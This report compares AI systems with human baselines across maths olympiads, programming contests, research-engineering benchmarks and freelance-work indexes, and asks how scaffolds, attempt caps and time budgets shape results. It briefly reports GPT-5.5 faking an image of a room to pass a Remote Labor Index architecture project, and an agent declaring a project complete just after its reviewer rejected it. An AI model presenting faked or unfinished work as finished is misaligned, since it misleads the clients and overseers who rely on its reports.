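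The 2026 marks of the British team give a rough idea of what Tao's selective team leader could achieve with real students. The British Mathematical Olympiad's *IMO 2026 results* (2026) list the score of each contestant on each problem. One of the six had a perfect paper, so a leader who could choose would simply have submitted that. The other five make a more informative test:

| | P1 | P2 | P3 | P4 | P5 | P6 | Total |
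|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the five students | 7 | 2.4 | 0.2 | 7 | 6.8 | 0.8 | 24.2 |
| Best answer among the five | 7 | 7 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 1 | 30 |
| Nvidia's system, after selection | 7 | 7 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 1 | 30 |

Selection would raise the five students' score from an average of 24.2, which earns silver, to 30, which earns gold. The resulting marks match Nvidia's on every problem by coincidence, but the match shows that an ordinary set of strong students could have produced the same score under the same kind of rule. Selection helps the typical member of a group far more than the best one. The strongest of the five scored 29 alone, so that student would have gained only one point.

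The table assumes a leader who always recognises the best answer, but Nvidia's system was a less reliable judge. Its internal scoring put the submitted proofs at about 32 points because it gave too much credit to the answers to Problems 3 and 6. Three outside models that later marked the proofs also gave those answers too much credit.

### The same model under different scaffolds

Tao's claim that a change of format could take a team from bronze to gold can be tested on AI systems, because researchers can keep the model the same. Yichen Huang and Lin Yang did this with Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was publicly available before the 2025 IMO. The model had earned about 32% of the marks when it wrote 32 solutions to each problem and selected the best. With a scaffold that made it check its proofs, list the errors and revise, it solved five of the six problems, as many as OpenAI's and Google's unreleased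 systems. In an early version of the experiment, the prompts for two of the problems also suggested a method, such as induction, the kind of help Tao's team leader gives.

Even the model's result without that scaffold depended on how people counted. Riehl wrote that none of five public models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, had produced a completely correct solution. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* credits Gemini with one solved problem if the best of four tries counts.

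The *AutoFyn Technical Report* (2026) makes a similar comparison on the 2026 problems, with five models run both in their makers' own coding agents and in AutoFyn, a scaffold for long tasks. A complete proof earned seven points, and one missing an essential step earned none. GLM 5.2 scored 20.7 points in its maker's agent and 32.0 in AutoFyn. The official boundaries that year were 16 for bronze, 23 for silver and 29 for gold, so the scaffold raised the model from bronze to gold, as Tao had predicted for students.

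The effect was much smaller for stronger models. GPT-5.6 Sol gained 2.0 points, and Claude Fable 5 completed the whole contest in both scaffolds. The weaker models failed Problem 3 in all 18 of their runs, whichever scaffold they used. So Tao was right that the conditions can decide which medal a middling system wins, but they do not seem to let every model solve every problem.

### Perfect scores in 2026

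In July 2026 two Chinese companies, Huawei and RedNote, each announced that its AI system had scored 42, the maximum, at the IMO in Shanghai. Only seven of the 666 students did the same. The systems tied with these students and could not have scored higher.

The conditions were stricter than in 2025. The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest* reports that companies received the problems only after the students had finished and had to submit within a time limit, which Nvidia's researchers put at 4.5 hours per session. RedNote said that the rules banned human intervention during the test and that its system's solutions went to the IMO's organisers for grading. Under these conditions, a leader cannot rewrite questions or give advice, and companies do not have to find their own graders.

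The rules did not equalise working time. Nvidia took part officially with hundreds of attempts per problem, so other entrants could presumably do the same. *RedNote's AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (Richard Chen, 2026) describes RedNote's dots-note-3.0 as the lightest of three models in its family. A light model needs little computing for a single run, but RedNote may have run it thousands of times. Neither Chen nor The Standard gives the number of attempts for RedNote or Huawei.

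Other results from the same summer suggest that heavy parallel computing was less necessary than it might have been a year earlier. Deedy Das, an American investor, gave the problems to four systems, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Axiom Math and Moonshot AI, and reported that each scored 42 points. Cline reports that a DeepSeek model scored 30 points, the same as Nvidia's system, using 12 cents of computing, enough to rent one high-end processor for a few minutes. By 2026, a system could reach gold level without hundreds of copies working in parallel. This doesn't show that OpenAI and Google managed without them in 2025, because the 2026 models were better and may have needed far fewer attempts.

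## Programming contests: how many attempts each side gets

In a programming contest, people and AI systems can both run code, so the tool that mattered most on the AIME no longer favours one side. The main remaining difference is the number of attempts. In five hours, a student might write a few programs for each problem, while an AI system can write thousands and submit the ones that look best. The International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), the programming counterpart of the IMO, caps how many programs anyone may submit, and OpenAI has published one system's scores with and without that cap.

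### How the olympiad counts attempts

IOI contestants work alone and have five hours to solve three problems on each of two days. They may run code but can't use the internet. When a contestant submits a program, an automatic judge runs it on hidden test inputs and checks whether it is correct, fast enough and within the memory limit.

Each problem is worth 100 points, divided among subtasks. An easy subtask might limit the list to a hundred numbers, so a slow method is good enough, while the full problem allows a million. A program earns the points for every subtask whose tests it passes. The judge reports these scores but doesn't reveal the inputs that caused a failure.

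IOI contestants may submit up to 50 programs per problem, and their best result on each subtask counts. Suppose one program solves two subtasks worth 20 and 30 points, and another fails both but solves a third worth 50. The contestant gets 100 points, although neither program earned more than 50. Human IOI scores therefore reflect several attempts, so comparing them with an AI system's score from a single attempt would be unfair to the AI system.

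*How Prompt Style Affects AI Accuracy and Speed in Competitive Programming* (2026) compares GPT-5.5 with human contestants who were allowed more attempts, and warns readers about the difference. GPT-5.5 submitted one program per task and got no feedback, while the contestants had 50 submissions. The model did better than the contestants on only one of the three tasks.

### o1-ioi and o3 at the 2024 olympiad

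OpenAI entered a system called o1-ioi in the 2024 IOI, with the organisers' permission. It was a version of the company's o1 model with extra training on programming. In *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025), OpenAI describes how the system chose its submissions:

1. It split each problem into its subtasks and wrote 10,000 programs for each one.
2. It wrote other programs to generate random test inputs, and still others to check that those inputs obeyed the problem's rules. It kept 256 inputs per subtask.
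3. It ran all the candidates on these inputs and put programs with identical outputs into the same group.
4. It ranked the groups using a trained scoring model, with penalties for programs that failed the public examples or its own tests. Each group also lost points whenever the system had already submitted one of its members.
5. It submitted the best program from the best group, taking the subtasks in turn from the hardest down, until it had solved them all or used its 50 submissions.

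Grouping helps because correct programs give the same output, unless a problem has several valid answers, while wrong programs can fail in many different ways. OpenAI's engineers designed this procedure by hand and tuned its weights by simulating earlier olympiads.

A February 2025 paper reported the result alongside that of a newer model, o3, on the same six problems. The threshold for gold was about 360 points out of 600.

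| System | Submissions per problem | How it chose them | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-ioi | 50 | At random | 156 |
| o1-ioi | 50 | Grouping and ranking | 213 |
| o1-ioi | 10,000 | No selection | 362.14 |
| o3 | 50 | The samples that had used the most computing | 395.64 |

o1-ioi placed at the 49th percentile of contestants when limited to 50 submissions, but would have cleared the gold medal cutoff by about two points with 10,000.

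Few comparisons between people and AI isolate the effect of an affordance this well. The first and third rows use the same model and problems, without sophisticated selection, so the 206-point difference comes from the cap on attempts. The hand-built procedure recovered 57 of those points, a little over a quarter. o1-ioi had evidently written many programs that were good enough for gold, but it couldn't identify them. OpenAI's Codex-S had the same weakness in 2021.

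Replacing the model while keeping the cap raised the score by 183 points, from 213 to 395.64. This comparison is less controlled, because OpenAI ran o3 after the contest, gave it whole problems instead of subtasks and used a different selection rule. But o3 produced only 1,024 programs per problem and did not use the grouping and ranking, which should have made its task harder. The olympiad also took place after o3's training data ended, and OpenAI did not find the problems when it searched that data.

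According to OpenAI, o3 had learned to do much of the checking itself. For some problems it wrote a slow program that was easy to get right, ran it on small inputs, and compared the results with those of its fast program. It did this while producing a single answer, so one "sample" from o3 could include several programs that it had written, run and corrected, much as a contestant does before submitting.

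The same paper tests the models on past contests from Codeforces, a website where programmers compete for an Elo-like rating. o1-ioi's rating was 1807 without selection, 2092 when it discarded programs that failed the public examples, and 2214 with the full procedure. o3's rating was 2724. In these simulations, the models got ten submissions per problem against the full set of tests. OpenAI acknowledged that these conditions differed slightly from those of human contestants, who see only the results of preliminary tests during a contest.

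Choosing which samples to submit can greatly improve a system's chance of solving a problem. On one Codeforces problem, only 12 of o3's 1,162 samples were correct, so ten samples drawn at random would have included a correct one about 10% of the time. After ranking, the ninth submission was correct, and the problem counted as solved.

### The 2025 collegiate finals

The International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC) doesn't cap submissions but penalizes wrong ones. A team gets credit for a problem only if its program passes every hidden test. Teams rank by the number of problems solved, and ties go to the team with the lowest total time, which includes 20 extra minutes for each wrong submission on a problem the team eventually solved. *Credit-Budgeted ICPC-Style Coding* (2026) argues that this penalty discourages careless trial and error and rewards testing before submission.

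Each team has three students, five hours and one shared computer, so two of the students are usually working on paper. The *Rules* of the north-western European regional contest follow those of the World Finals in letting a team bring three copies of a reference document.

At the ICPC finals in Baku in September 2025, OpenAI's system solved all 12 problems and Google's solved 10. The best human team, from St. Petersburg State University, solved 11. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI outperforms humans and Google at the world's top collegiate programming contest*, OpenAI said its system got the same PDF and the same five hours as the students, and sent its programs to an official ICPC judge.

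According to details Willison (2025) collected from OpenAI's staff, GPT-5 and an experimental model both wrote programs, and the experimental model chose which to submit. The models could compile and test their code but had no internet access. The first submission was correct on 11 problems, and the hardest problem took nine submissions.

OpenAI's models solved 12 problems with 20 submissions. According to the final scoreboard from ICPC (2025), the St. Petersburg team solved 11 with 21 submissions, and the second-placed University of Tokyo solved 10 with 11. The St. Petersburg team's ten wrong submissions account for 200 of the 1,478 minutes in its total time. Unlike o1-ioi, with its 10,000 submissions, OpenAI's ICPC models made no more submissions than the best human team, so extra guesses can't explain their win. OpenAI hasn't disclosed how many programs its models wrote and discarded before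 submitting those 20.

Google's entry, a version of Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, competed remotely and started ten minutes late. *Gemini achieves gold-medal level at the International Collegiate Programming Contest World Finals* (Lin and Cheng, 2025) describes several agents that each propose a solution, run code and tests in their own terminals, and then improve their programs using all the agents' attempts. The system solved eight problems in 45 minutes. Its total of 677 minutes would have placed it second, well ahead of Tokyo's 1,116 for the same number of problems. It also solved one problem that no university team solved.

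Sharing one computer probably accounts for some of that difference in speed, because three students with three computers could have coded in parallel, as Gemini's agents did. It seems less likely that two more computers would have let any team solve the problem that no team solved.

Lin and Cheng say that the ICPC confirmed Google's solutions but did not validate the system or the process behind them. One commenter on a Codeforces post by jonathanirvings wondered what the "oversight" that OpenAI mentioned had involved. Another suspected that ICPC problems suit AI systems better than problems from other contests do.

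In a later experiment without this restraint on submissions, *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) generated up to 1,000 programs for each 2025 ICPC problem and submitted them after an initial filter. If only the last of 1,000 submissions were correct, the penalty on that problem alone would be 19,980 minutes, or almost 14 days. The team would still get credit for solving it, because penalties only break ties. A count of problems solved under these conditions is more comparable to o1-ioi's score with 10,000 submissions than to a contest result.

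### AtCoder, where a person finished first

In July 2025, the Japanese contest organiser AtCoder held the heuristic division of its World Tour Finals. Heuristic contests use optimisation problems, such as planning efficient routes, that nobody is expected to solve perfectly. A program scores more points for a better solution instead of passing or failing.

The Decoder's *An OpenAI AI model finished second in the AtCoder Heuristics World Finals* reports that the model worked for ten hours without human help, under the same rules as the other contestants. It led early, fell behind and caught up again, but a veteran competitor known as FakePsyho overtook it at the last moment, leaving it in second place. OpenAI sponsored the contest and did not say which model it had entered.

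OpenAI's entry lost to FakePsyho even though this format should favor a system that can write many programs. Contestants can usually run a program on practice inputs and see whether the score has improved, so they don't have o1-ioi's problem of finding a correct program among thousands of wrong ones. This was a single contest with a close finish, but the result suggests that producing and comparing drafts quickly was not yet a substitute for FakePsyho's ideas.

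### The 2026 olympiad

By August 2026 an AI system could outscore every contestant at the IOI without exceeding the cap on attempts. Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues ran an Nvidia system on the problems during the contest in Tashkent (*Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions*, 2026). It scored 535.4 out of 600. The gold threshold was 361.12, and the top human score was 498.27, by Xu Qiwen of China, according to Global Times' *China tops medal table at International Olympiad in Informatics* (2026).

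Nvidia's system had the same two five-hour sessions as the contestants, with no internet access, 50 submissions per problem and at most one submission a minute. The run was unofficial, and the IOI did not supervise it. The system ran on up to 760 high-end processors at once, and Ficek and colleagues say this was not an equal-resource comparison.

The system worked in five rounds. In each of the first four, it wrote 200 programs per problem, submitted ten that differed from one another, and used the judge's subtask scores to guide the next round. In the last round, it wrote 1,000 programs, tested them on inputs it had generated, and submitted the ten that ranked highest. Altogether, it wrote 1,800 programs for each problem and submitted 50.

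The researchers also compressed the model so that it ran 3.7 times as fast. On the 2025 problems, this lowered its score with one program per problem from 59.4% to 52.8%. They accepted the lower score because they had a fixed ten hours and preferred to make more attempts, even if each was slightly worse.

Their tests on the 2025 IOI, where gold required 438.3 points, show what repeated attempts were worth to two earlier models:

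| Model | One program per problem | 50 submissions, with feedback | 200 submissions, no feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3-Nano-CC | 291 | 468 | 461 |
| Nemotron-3-Ultra-CC | 304 | 502 | 505 |

Both models needed several submissions to reach gold, as did GLM-5.2, the strongest of the other models in the study, which scored about 396 with one program per problem. Fifty submissions with the judge's feedback were about as valuable as 200 without it. Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, had already reached gold on these problems within the cap, using gpt-oss-120b and a method much like o1-ioi's. They were the first to do so with an open-weight model.

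The lead over Xu was less secure than the gold medal. After the contest, Ficek and colleagues ran a simpler version of the system five times. It averaged 521.72, but its lowest score was 495.0, about three points below Xu's. Every run scored more than 130 points above the gold threshold.

### Whether the same limit gives the same opportunity

One could object that attempts are not a tool. A calculator helps anyone who can press the keys, but a contestant can't type 10,000 programs for each of three problems in five hours, which would take 100 submissions a minute. Even using the permitted 50 per problem would mean submitting every two minutes for the whole contest. On this view, o1-ioi's 362 points reflect the system's own speed, and a cap only penalises it for being fast.

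The objection is right about people, whose scores would hardly change if the cap were raised to 10,000 submissions. H1 would therefore be almost the same as H0 in the four-cell table. Allowing each side 10,000 submissions would match conditions only nominally, like giving programming software to people who can't program.

But each submission also returns a verdict based on hidden tests that only the organisers have. Writing programs quickly is part of a system's skill, while the verdicts come from outside. o1-ioi's scores show that it lacked verdicts, since it had already written thousands of programs when the 50-submission cap held it to 213 points. Attempts therefore count as an affordance, even though people can't use very many of them. As with pass@100, the higher score from more attempts is a fair guide to usefulness only for someone who has thorough tests to run.

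A cap of 50 submissions is a better match because people can use a fair part of it, but it limits only the judge's verdicts, not private testing. In *Beyond the Verdict*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) show how much a system can gain from private checking under the same cap. They trained a second model to examine a program, run its own tests and look for an input that breaks it, without access to the hidden tests. On the 2026 IOI problems, gpt-oss-120b had an expected score of 334.6 when it revised its programs using the official judge's feedback. The private checker's help raised this to 385.46, above the gold threshold.

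Contestants also test their programs before submitting them, but they have to do it alone and in the same hours they need for solving the problems. Nvidia's system could check a thousand programs while it wrote more, much as the proof-writing systems at the IMO could judge hundreds of proofs within contest time. OpenAI's researchers called the ability to think in parallel an "innate advantage" over people. They reduced this advantage in their Codeforces simulations by ignoring how quickly o3 had finished. For each problem o3 solved, they gave it the median score of the people who had solved that problem after the same number of failed attempts.

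## Research engineering and paid work: people and agents with the same tools and different hours

Contest rules exclude much of what professionals normally use, such as the internet, an AI assistant and the chance to return to a problem the next day. Several studies of engineering and freelance work have let people keep most of these. When people and agents have similar tools, the biggest remaining difference is often how long each works, and in one influential study the winner depended on the number of hours.

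### RE-Bench

METR, a non-profit organisation that measures how much AI agents can do on their own, published RE-Bench in 2024. It consists of seven tasks of the kind that machine-learning engineers do in research. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, list them:

- Speed up a script that fine-tunes a language model, without changing what the script does.
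- Write a fast program for a graphics processor that computes running totals.
- Repair a language model whose table of internal word representations is in the wrong order.
- Predict the best model size and training length for a large training run, using only much smaller runs.
- Build a text-prediction model from a limited set of operations that excludes division and exponentiation.
- Fine-tune the small model GPT-2 into a good chatbot.
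- Write prompts and a scaffold that get GPT-3.5 to solve as many contest problems as possible in the programming language Rust.

A program scores each result on a continuous scale, such as running time or win rate, so a participant with a working answer can keep improving it. A test scored only as right or wrong would show much less about the value of extra hours.

Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* says that more than 60 experts made 71 attempts of eight hours each. They worked in the same computing environment as the agents and could earn bonuses and use AI tools. Apart from time, which METR varied, the conditions were close to matched.

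Given two hours, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. Given eight hours, the experts were slightly ahead, and given 32 hours, they scored twice as high as the agents. The agents ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-preview, two leading models of late 2024.

These budgets count total working time, so an agent could spend eight hours on a single run or on sixteen half-hour runs, of which only the best counted. Each expert attempt lasted eight hours, so a 32-hour score must be the best of four attempts rather than the result of one person working on a problem for four days.

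Between two and eight hours, the experts overtook the agents by improving their own work. Beyond eight hours, their lead grew because the best of several attempts counted, and several people probably differ more in their ideas than repeated runs of one model do. The agents' fourfold lead at two hours was also partly due to the schedule. After two hours, experts who had planned for eight may still have been reading the code, while an agent on a short run had already finished.

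### Whether people still gain more from extra hours

*PaperBench* (2025) found a similar reversal on a longer task, which was to replicate the results of a published machine-learning paper. Eight people who had or were working towards a doctorate in machine learning received nearly the same instructions as the agents. OpenAI's o1 led in the early hours, but the people overtook it after 24 hours. Their scores rose slowly at first, perhaps because they had to understand the paper. The human hours included nights when a participant's experiments ran unattended, so 24 counted hours could include much less than 24 hours of human effort.

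No later study appears to have tested people and newer agents on RE-Bench at several time budgets. METR still uses the seven tasks in a larger test, which provides indirect evidence about the eight-hour result. An agent succeeds on these tasks if it reaches the average score of experts who worked for seven to nine hours. In May 2026, METR added results for Claude Mythos Preview to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* and, on the same day, a warning that measurements above 16 human hours are unreliable. METR would hardly need that warning if the best models still struggled with eight-hour tasks, so the experts' narrow lead at eight hours has probably gone.

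The experts' lead at 32 hours is harder to judge. Epoch AI suspected that its mathematicians would have gained a lot from more time, while several studies from 2026 suggest that many agents gain little from it. In *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (2026), 101 agents worked for 12 hours on a machine-learning problem. Their average score was 52.0 after six hours and 52.7 after 12. Taking the better of two separate six-hour runs, which uses the same 12 hours of agent time, gave 57.6. The six-hour scores came from agents that had planned for 12 hours, so a tighter deadline might have changed them. Even so, the result suggests that RE-Bench helped its agents by letting them split a long budget into short runs. The experts' lead at 32 hours might have been larger if the agents had been limited to a single continuous run.

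*ResearchGym* (2026) found that agents' gains on research tasks levelled off after about nine hours, when they spent more of their effort on retries, debugging and near-identical experiments. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) followed two long research projects in which both agents stopped with more than half of their model-use budget unspent. One declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, just after its own automated reviewer had rejected the paper again. A human researcher would probably have kept working. Equal time limits therefore don't guarantee equal working time, even when the agent can check the time.

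*AREX-2* (2026) describes an agent trained for long tasks that kept improving with more time. On a set of 188 programming problems, it scored 65.9 after two hours and 70.7 after five, with almost half of that gain in the last hour. DeepSeek-V4-Pro stopped improving at 44.7 after two hours. AI agents therefore don't always level off early, though five hours is too short to show how AREX-2 would perform with 32.

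None of these four studies included people. The studies support the narrower claim that many agents use long budgets badly, but they do not show whether experts with 32 hours would still beat the best agents of late 2026.

### Human time as a measuring scale

METR also uses human working time to express how difficult a task is. Its *time horizon* for a model is the length of task, measured by how long skilled people take, at which the model is likely to succeed half the time. Kwa and colleagues collected 170 tasks, from picking out a file in three seconds to speeding up a trading simulation in eight hours. They timed people on most of these, had each agent try every task about eight times, and fitted a curve:

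p = σ(β × (log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

Here p is the model's chance of success, t is the time a human takes to do the task, and β sets how quickly p falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and p is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. For OpenAI's o3, this horizon was about 110 minutes. Horizons for an 80% chance of success were four to six times shorter.

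The formula for the time horizon doesn't include the agent's own working time. According to METR, agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that an agent works for two hours. It also doesn't mean that the agent can do everything a person can do in two hours, because the tasks are mostly well-specified software problems that a program can score.

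METR generally gave people the same instructions and affordances as the agents, but its rules on AI use were inconsistent. Most of the longer tasks come from a collection called HCAST, where METR discarded attempts that used forbidden AI tools. On the RE-Bench tasks, people could use AI. Eight hours on RE-Bench is therefore AI-assisted time, unlike an hour on HCAST. Kwa and colleagues note that the help may have raised the experts' RE-Bench scores, which would make the pass mark harder for agents to reach.

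Familiarity with the work makes a much bigger difference. METR took a few real problems from one of its own software projects and timed its staff and outside contractors on them. One problem took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81. Across the problems, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers. The agents' results fitted the contractors' times, so METR recommends reading its horizons as what a new hire or freelancer could do. A model with a one-hour horizon may be no help with a job that takes an experienced colleague an hour. METR (2026) estimates that smaller choices about how to count human time could also change a horizon by a factor of more than 1.25.

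People also failed often, succeeding in only 286 of 558 attempts on the longer tasks. METR used only the successful attempts to set task lengths. This probably makes the hardest tasks look shorter than they are, because people who found them slow tended not to finish, and would therefore understate the models' horizons.

When Kwa and colleagues applied the time-horizon formula to the human experts, they got about 1.5 hours, although METR paid people for up to eight hours per task. Taken literally, that figure means o3 had already passed the experts whose times make up the scale. METR thinks the figure is artificially low because its payments rewarded people for giving up on a difficult task for one where they could expect to earn more.

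*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?*, a forum post, gives the human failures more weight. It defines a model's horizon as the longest task on which the model is more reliable than METR's participants, and finds that this horizon doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for METR's 50% measure over the same period. This definition compares models with people more directly than METR's fixed threshold does. But if people abandoned tasks because of how METR paid them, the faster trend partly reflects their incentives. METR could check this by paying a new group only for finished tasks, and enough to make the long ones worthwhile.

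### People with an AI assistant as the baseline

Someone with the same model as the agent could always match the agent by submitting the model's answer, but people often don't, as the physicians with GPT-4 showed.

*AppSci-Bench* comes close to isolating what a person adds. Each of its tasks is to build an AI agent for a business after questioning a simulated customer about what it should do. The participants used Claude Code running Claude Opus 4.8, and the benchmark compares their results with those of Opus 4.8 working by itself, averaged over three builds:

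| What the new agent has to do | Two human attempts | Human average | AI average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check supplier invoices | 0.99, 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.72 |
| Summarise customer calls | 0.45, 0.74 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| Find policy violations in documents | 0.43, 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.35 |
| Make slides | 0.43, 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.70 |
| Handle airline bookings | 0.56, 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| Answer questions from a sales database | 0.51, 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
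| Help bank customers | 0.09, 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.09 |

The people averaged 0.58 across the seven tasks, and the AI system averaged 0.54. The people scored higher on four tasks and lower on three, including slides, where the AI system beat both people.

The AI system would have won by 19 points if the weaker of the two people had summarised the customer calls alone, and lost by 10 if the stronger one had. The AI scores also varied, especially on invoices.

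The AI system used the benchmark's own scaffold and had a limit of three hours, while people used Claude Code and had a soft limit of four. Opus 5, a newer model that was not in the human comparison, scored 59.1% on the benchmark's main measure with Claude Code and 44.7% with the benchmark's scaffold. A scaffold difference that large could easily account for the people's four-point lead.

The clearest human advantage was finding out what the customer wanted. People obtained 83% of the requirements, compared with 59% for Opus 4.8 and 65% for Opus 5. They typically asked more than 20 questions and kept returning to the customer during the work, whereas the AI system tended to ask first and then build.

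*AgentDS Technical Report* (Luo, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger comparison in which people had much more time. It used a data-science competition with 17 challenges, such as predicting hospital readmissions or detecting insurance fraud, drawn from six industries. Eighty people in 29 teams had ten days in October 2025, could submit up to 100 answers per challenge, and could use any AI tools. After the competition, the researchers ran three coding agents on the same challenges without human help and worked out where each would have ranked. MorphMind would have placed 9th, Claude Code 10th and Julius AI 11th, all running on Claude Opus 4.7.

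Luo and colleagues conclude that human expertise remains essential and that people working with AI outperform either alone. The ranking is weak evidence for both claims. The agents had ten minutes per challenge, or less than three hours for all 17, while the teams had ten days. Without a longer run by the agents, we can't tell how much of the teams' lead came from expertise and how much from time. All teams were also free to use AI, so the competition had no group of people working without it.

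Other conditions favoured the agents. They used a model newer than the teams' tools, and the scoring rewarded them for entering every challenge. A skipped challenge counted as zero, and the median team's overall score was 0.156 out of 1. A team that came first in every challenge for one industry and skipped the other five industries would have scored 1/6, or 0.167. Ninth place out of 29 therefore doesn't mean that an agent did better work than 20 teams on the challenges those teams attempted.

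The comparison could help a company whose data scientists already use AI assistants decide whether it still gains from involving the data scientists, provided the agents got a realistic amount of time. It is a poor measure of whether AI has passed human skill, because the baseline rises whenever the assistants improve. An expert who repeated RE-Bench today with current tools would perform much better than the same expert did in 2024.

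### The Remote Labor Index

The most demanding human standard in this kind of work is a professional's finished product. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) collects 240 freelance projects, including product designs, animations, floor plans and data analyses. Most came from freelancers who sold the researchers samples of their past work. Each project includes the client's brief, the input files and the professional's finished work. The median project took 11.5 hours and cost $200, but a few took more than 100 hours or cost over $10,000.

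An AI agent receives the brief and the files and produces its own version. Human evaluators compare this version with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least equal in standard. The share of projects that pass is the *automation rate*. Scale Labs, which helps run the index, takes a majority vote of three evaluators and reports 94.4% agreement among them.

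In October 2025, the best agent had a pass rate of 2.5% on the projects. By July 2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

Some of the early rise may have come from better conditions for the agents. In the July tests they had up to 24 hours per project, a desktop with more than 30 professional applications, and a powerful graphics processor when the task needed one. A second agent criticised each draft as a demanding client would, and the first agent revised it. The Center for AI Safety says this loop improved the results, but reports no score without it. The difference between Fable 5 and Opus 4.8, which scored 8.3% in the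 same tests, is better evidence that the models improved, although Fable 5 could also spend up to $150 per project and Opus 4.8 only $50.

Both the professionals and the agents had tools, but their hours were not matched. The professionals used whatever software they owned and took as long as the job needed, while the agents had a fixed limit on time and money. A test at equal cost would have set different limits again. The index therefore tests whether the product is good enough, regardless of how either side made it. This is a fair test for a client deciding whether to hire a freelancer or run an agent, but it provides little evidence about which side is more skilled per hour.

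The index also has no human baseline in the usual sense. It uses the original professional's work as the standard, so people score 100% by definition. Nobody has given the same briefs to a second group of freelancers to see how often they would match the first. They would surely fail on some projects, particularly if the original freelancers had chosen their better work to sell as samples. An agent could therefore equal a typical freelancer with a score well below 100%, but without a measured human score, we don't know how far 41.3% is from that level.

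The evaluators have to be people for now. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and adjusted it until it agreed with human evaluators about older models. It then gave GPT-5.5 a rate of 17.9%, while human evaluators gave it 6.3%. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake a picture of a room, and its actual 3D model was crude. An evaluator could discover this only by opening the 3D model in the right software.

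METR measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a human, but that time does not predict whether agents succeed on these projects. The agents did about as well on jobs that had taken professionals a long time as on short ones, and sometimes slightly better. They could finish some digital art in minutes that would take a person hours, but they could not transcribe music, which a skilled musician does quickly. METR's scale may work for software, where longer tasks tend to be harder for agents, but not for paid work in general.

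In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) expect progress on the index to go along with real usefulness, but note that its projects are well defined and fairly self-contained. Even a very high score would not mean that an agent could take over a profession. Mazeika and colleagues left out projects that required interaction with other people, so an agent never has to ask a client what the brief means. In AppSci-Bench, people had their clearest lead in that part of the job.

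## What the cases share, and which baseline suits which claim

The cases so far sort into four groups by what happened when someone changed the conditions, or by what nobody has measured.

| Outcome | Case | What the AI had | What people had | What changed later | What happened to the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap narrowed but survived | Difficult diagnoses | Scaffold, no references | Memory only | Some physicians got textbooks and the internet | AI lead fell from 61 points to 47 |
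| | Medication questions | No references | Memory only | Physicians got drug references | AI lead fell from 25 points to 12 |
| | StarCraft II | View of the whole map, very fast bursts | One screen at a time | AI got a camera and a cap on actions | From 10–0 against two professionals to a rank above 99.8% of players |
| Aided result, then one under contest rules | AIME | Python: 99.5% | Pencil and paper | AI lost its tools | A newer model scored 100% |
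| | Mathematical Olympiad | Translated problems, proof checker, up to three days: 28 points | Two 4.5-hour papers | AI worked in prose within contest time | Newer systems scored 35, then 42 |
| | Informatics olympiad | 10,000 submissions per problem: 362 points | 50 submissions per problem | AI got the same cap | Same model scored 213, a newer one 396 |
| Order reversed with more time | RE-Bench | Similar tools | Similar tools | Budget rose from 2 hours to 32 | AI's fourfold lead became a twofold lead for people |
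| | PaperBench | Nearly the same instructions | Nearly the same instructions | The clock ran past 24 hours | People overtook the AI |
| No comparable human measurement | Chess, 2006 | Opening book, endgame tables, fast search | View of the book, a practice copy | Nothing | Effect of the rules unknown |
| | *Jeopardy!* | Stored library, electronic signal | Memory, human reflexes | Nothing | Effect of the buzzer unknown |
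| | FrontierMath | No web search | Laptops and the web, on 23 problems | Nothing | Roughly level on the 23, only an estimate for the full test |
| | Humanity's Last Exam | Search and Python | Not stated | Nothing | Unknown |
| | Remote Labor Index | Professional software, limits on time and money | Own software, as long as needed | Nothing | 41.3% of projects pass, but no second group of freelancers has tried them |

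When researchers made conditions more equal, they usually did it by restricting the machine. They limited AlphaStar to a camera view, took Python away from a language model and capped the number of submissions. Only the two medical studies gave people more and then measured them again. Restricting the machine is cheaper, but it shows only whether the AI system needs the aid, not what people could do with it.

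In all three contests, the model also changed along with the rules. A newer system's gold medal under contest conditions shows that AI no longer needs days of computing or thousands of submissions, but not how much they helped the older system. Only the informatics olympiad has scores for the same model under both sets of rules. In each contest, the result under contest rules followed the aided one within about a year. That is some reason to treat passing a human baseline with aid as an early sign of passing it without aid, though AI improved unusually fast in these contests and companies were eager to publish.

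Arguments about whether a comparison was fair often go unresolved because the two sides apply different standards of fairness. Five standards come up repeatedly, and each suits a different claim.

### The same conditions for both

Giving people and AI the same questions, tools, time and attempts supports a claim about which does better under those conditions, but identical conditions can suit one side much better than the other. Cowley, Natter and colleagues (2022) start from this problem in *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance*. They recommend designing the test around the differences between human and machine cognition, matching the individual trials, and following good practice from psychology, such as pilot runs, attention checks and reporting how much participants vary.

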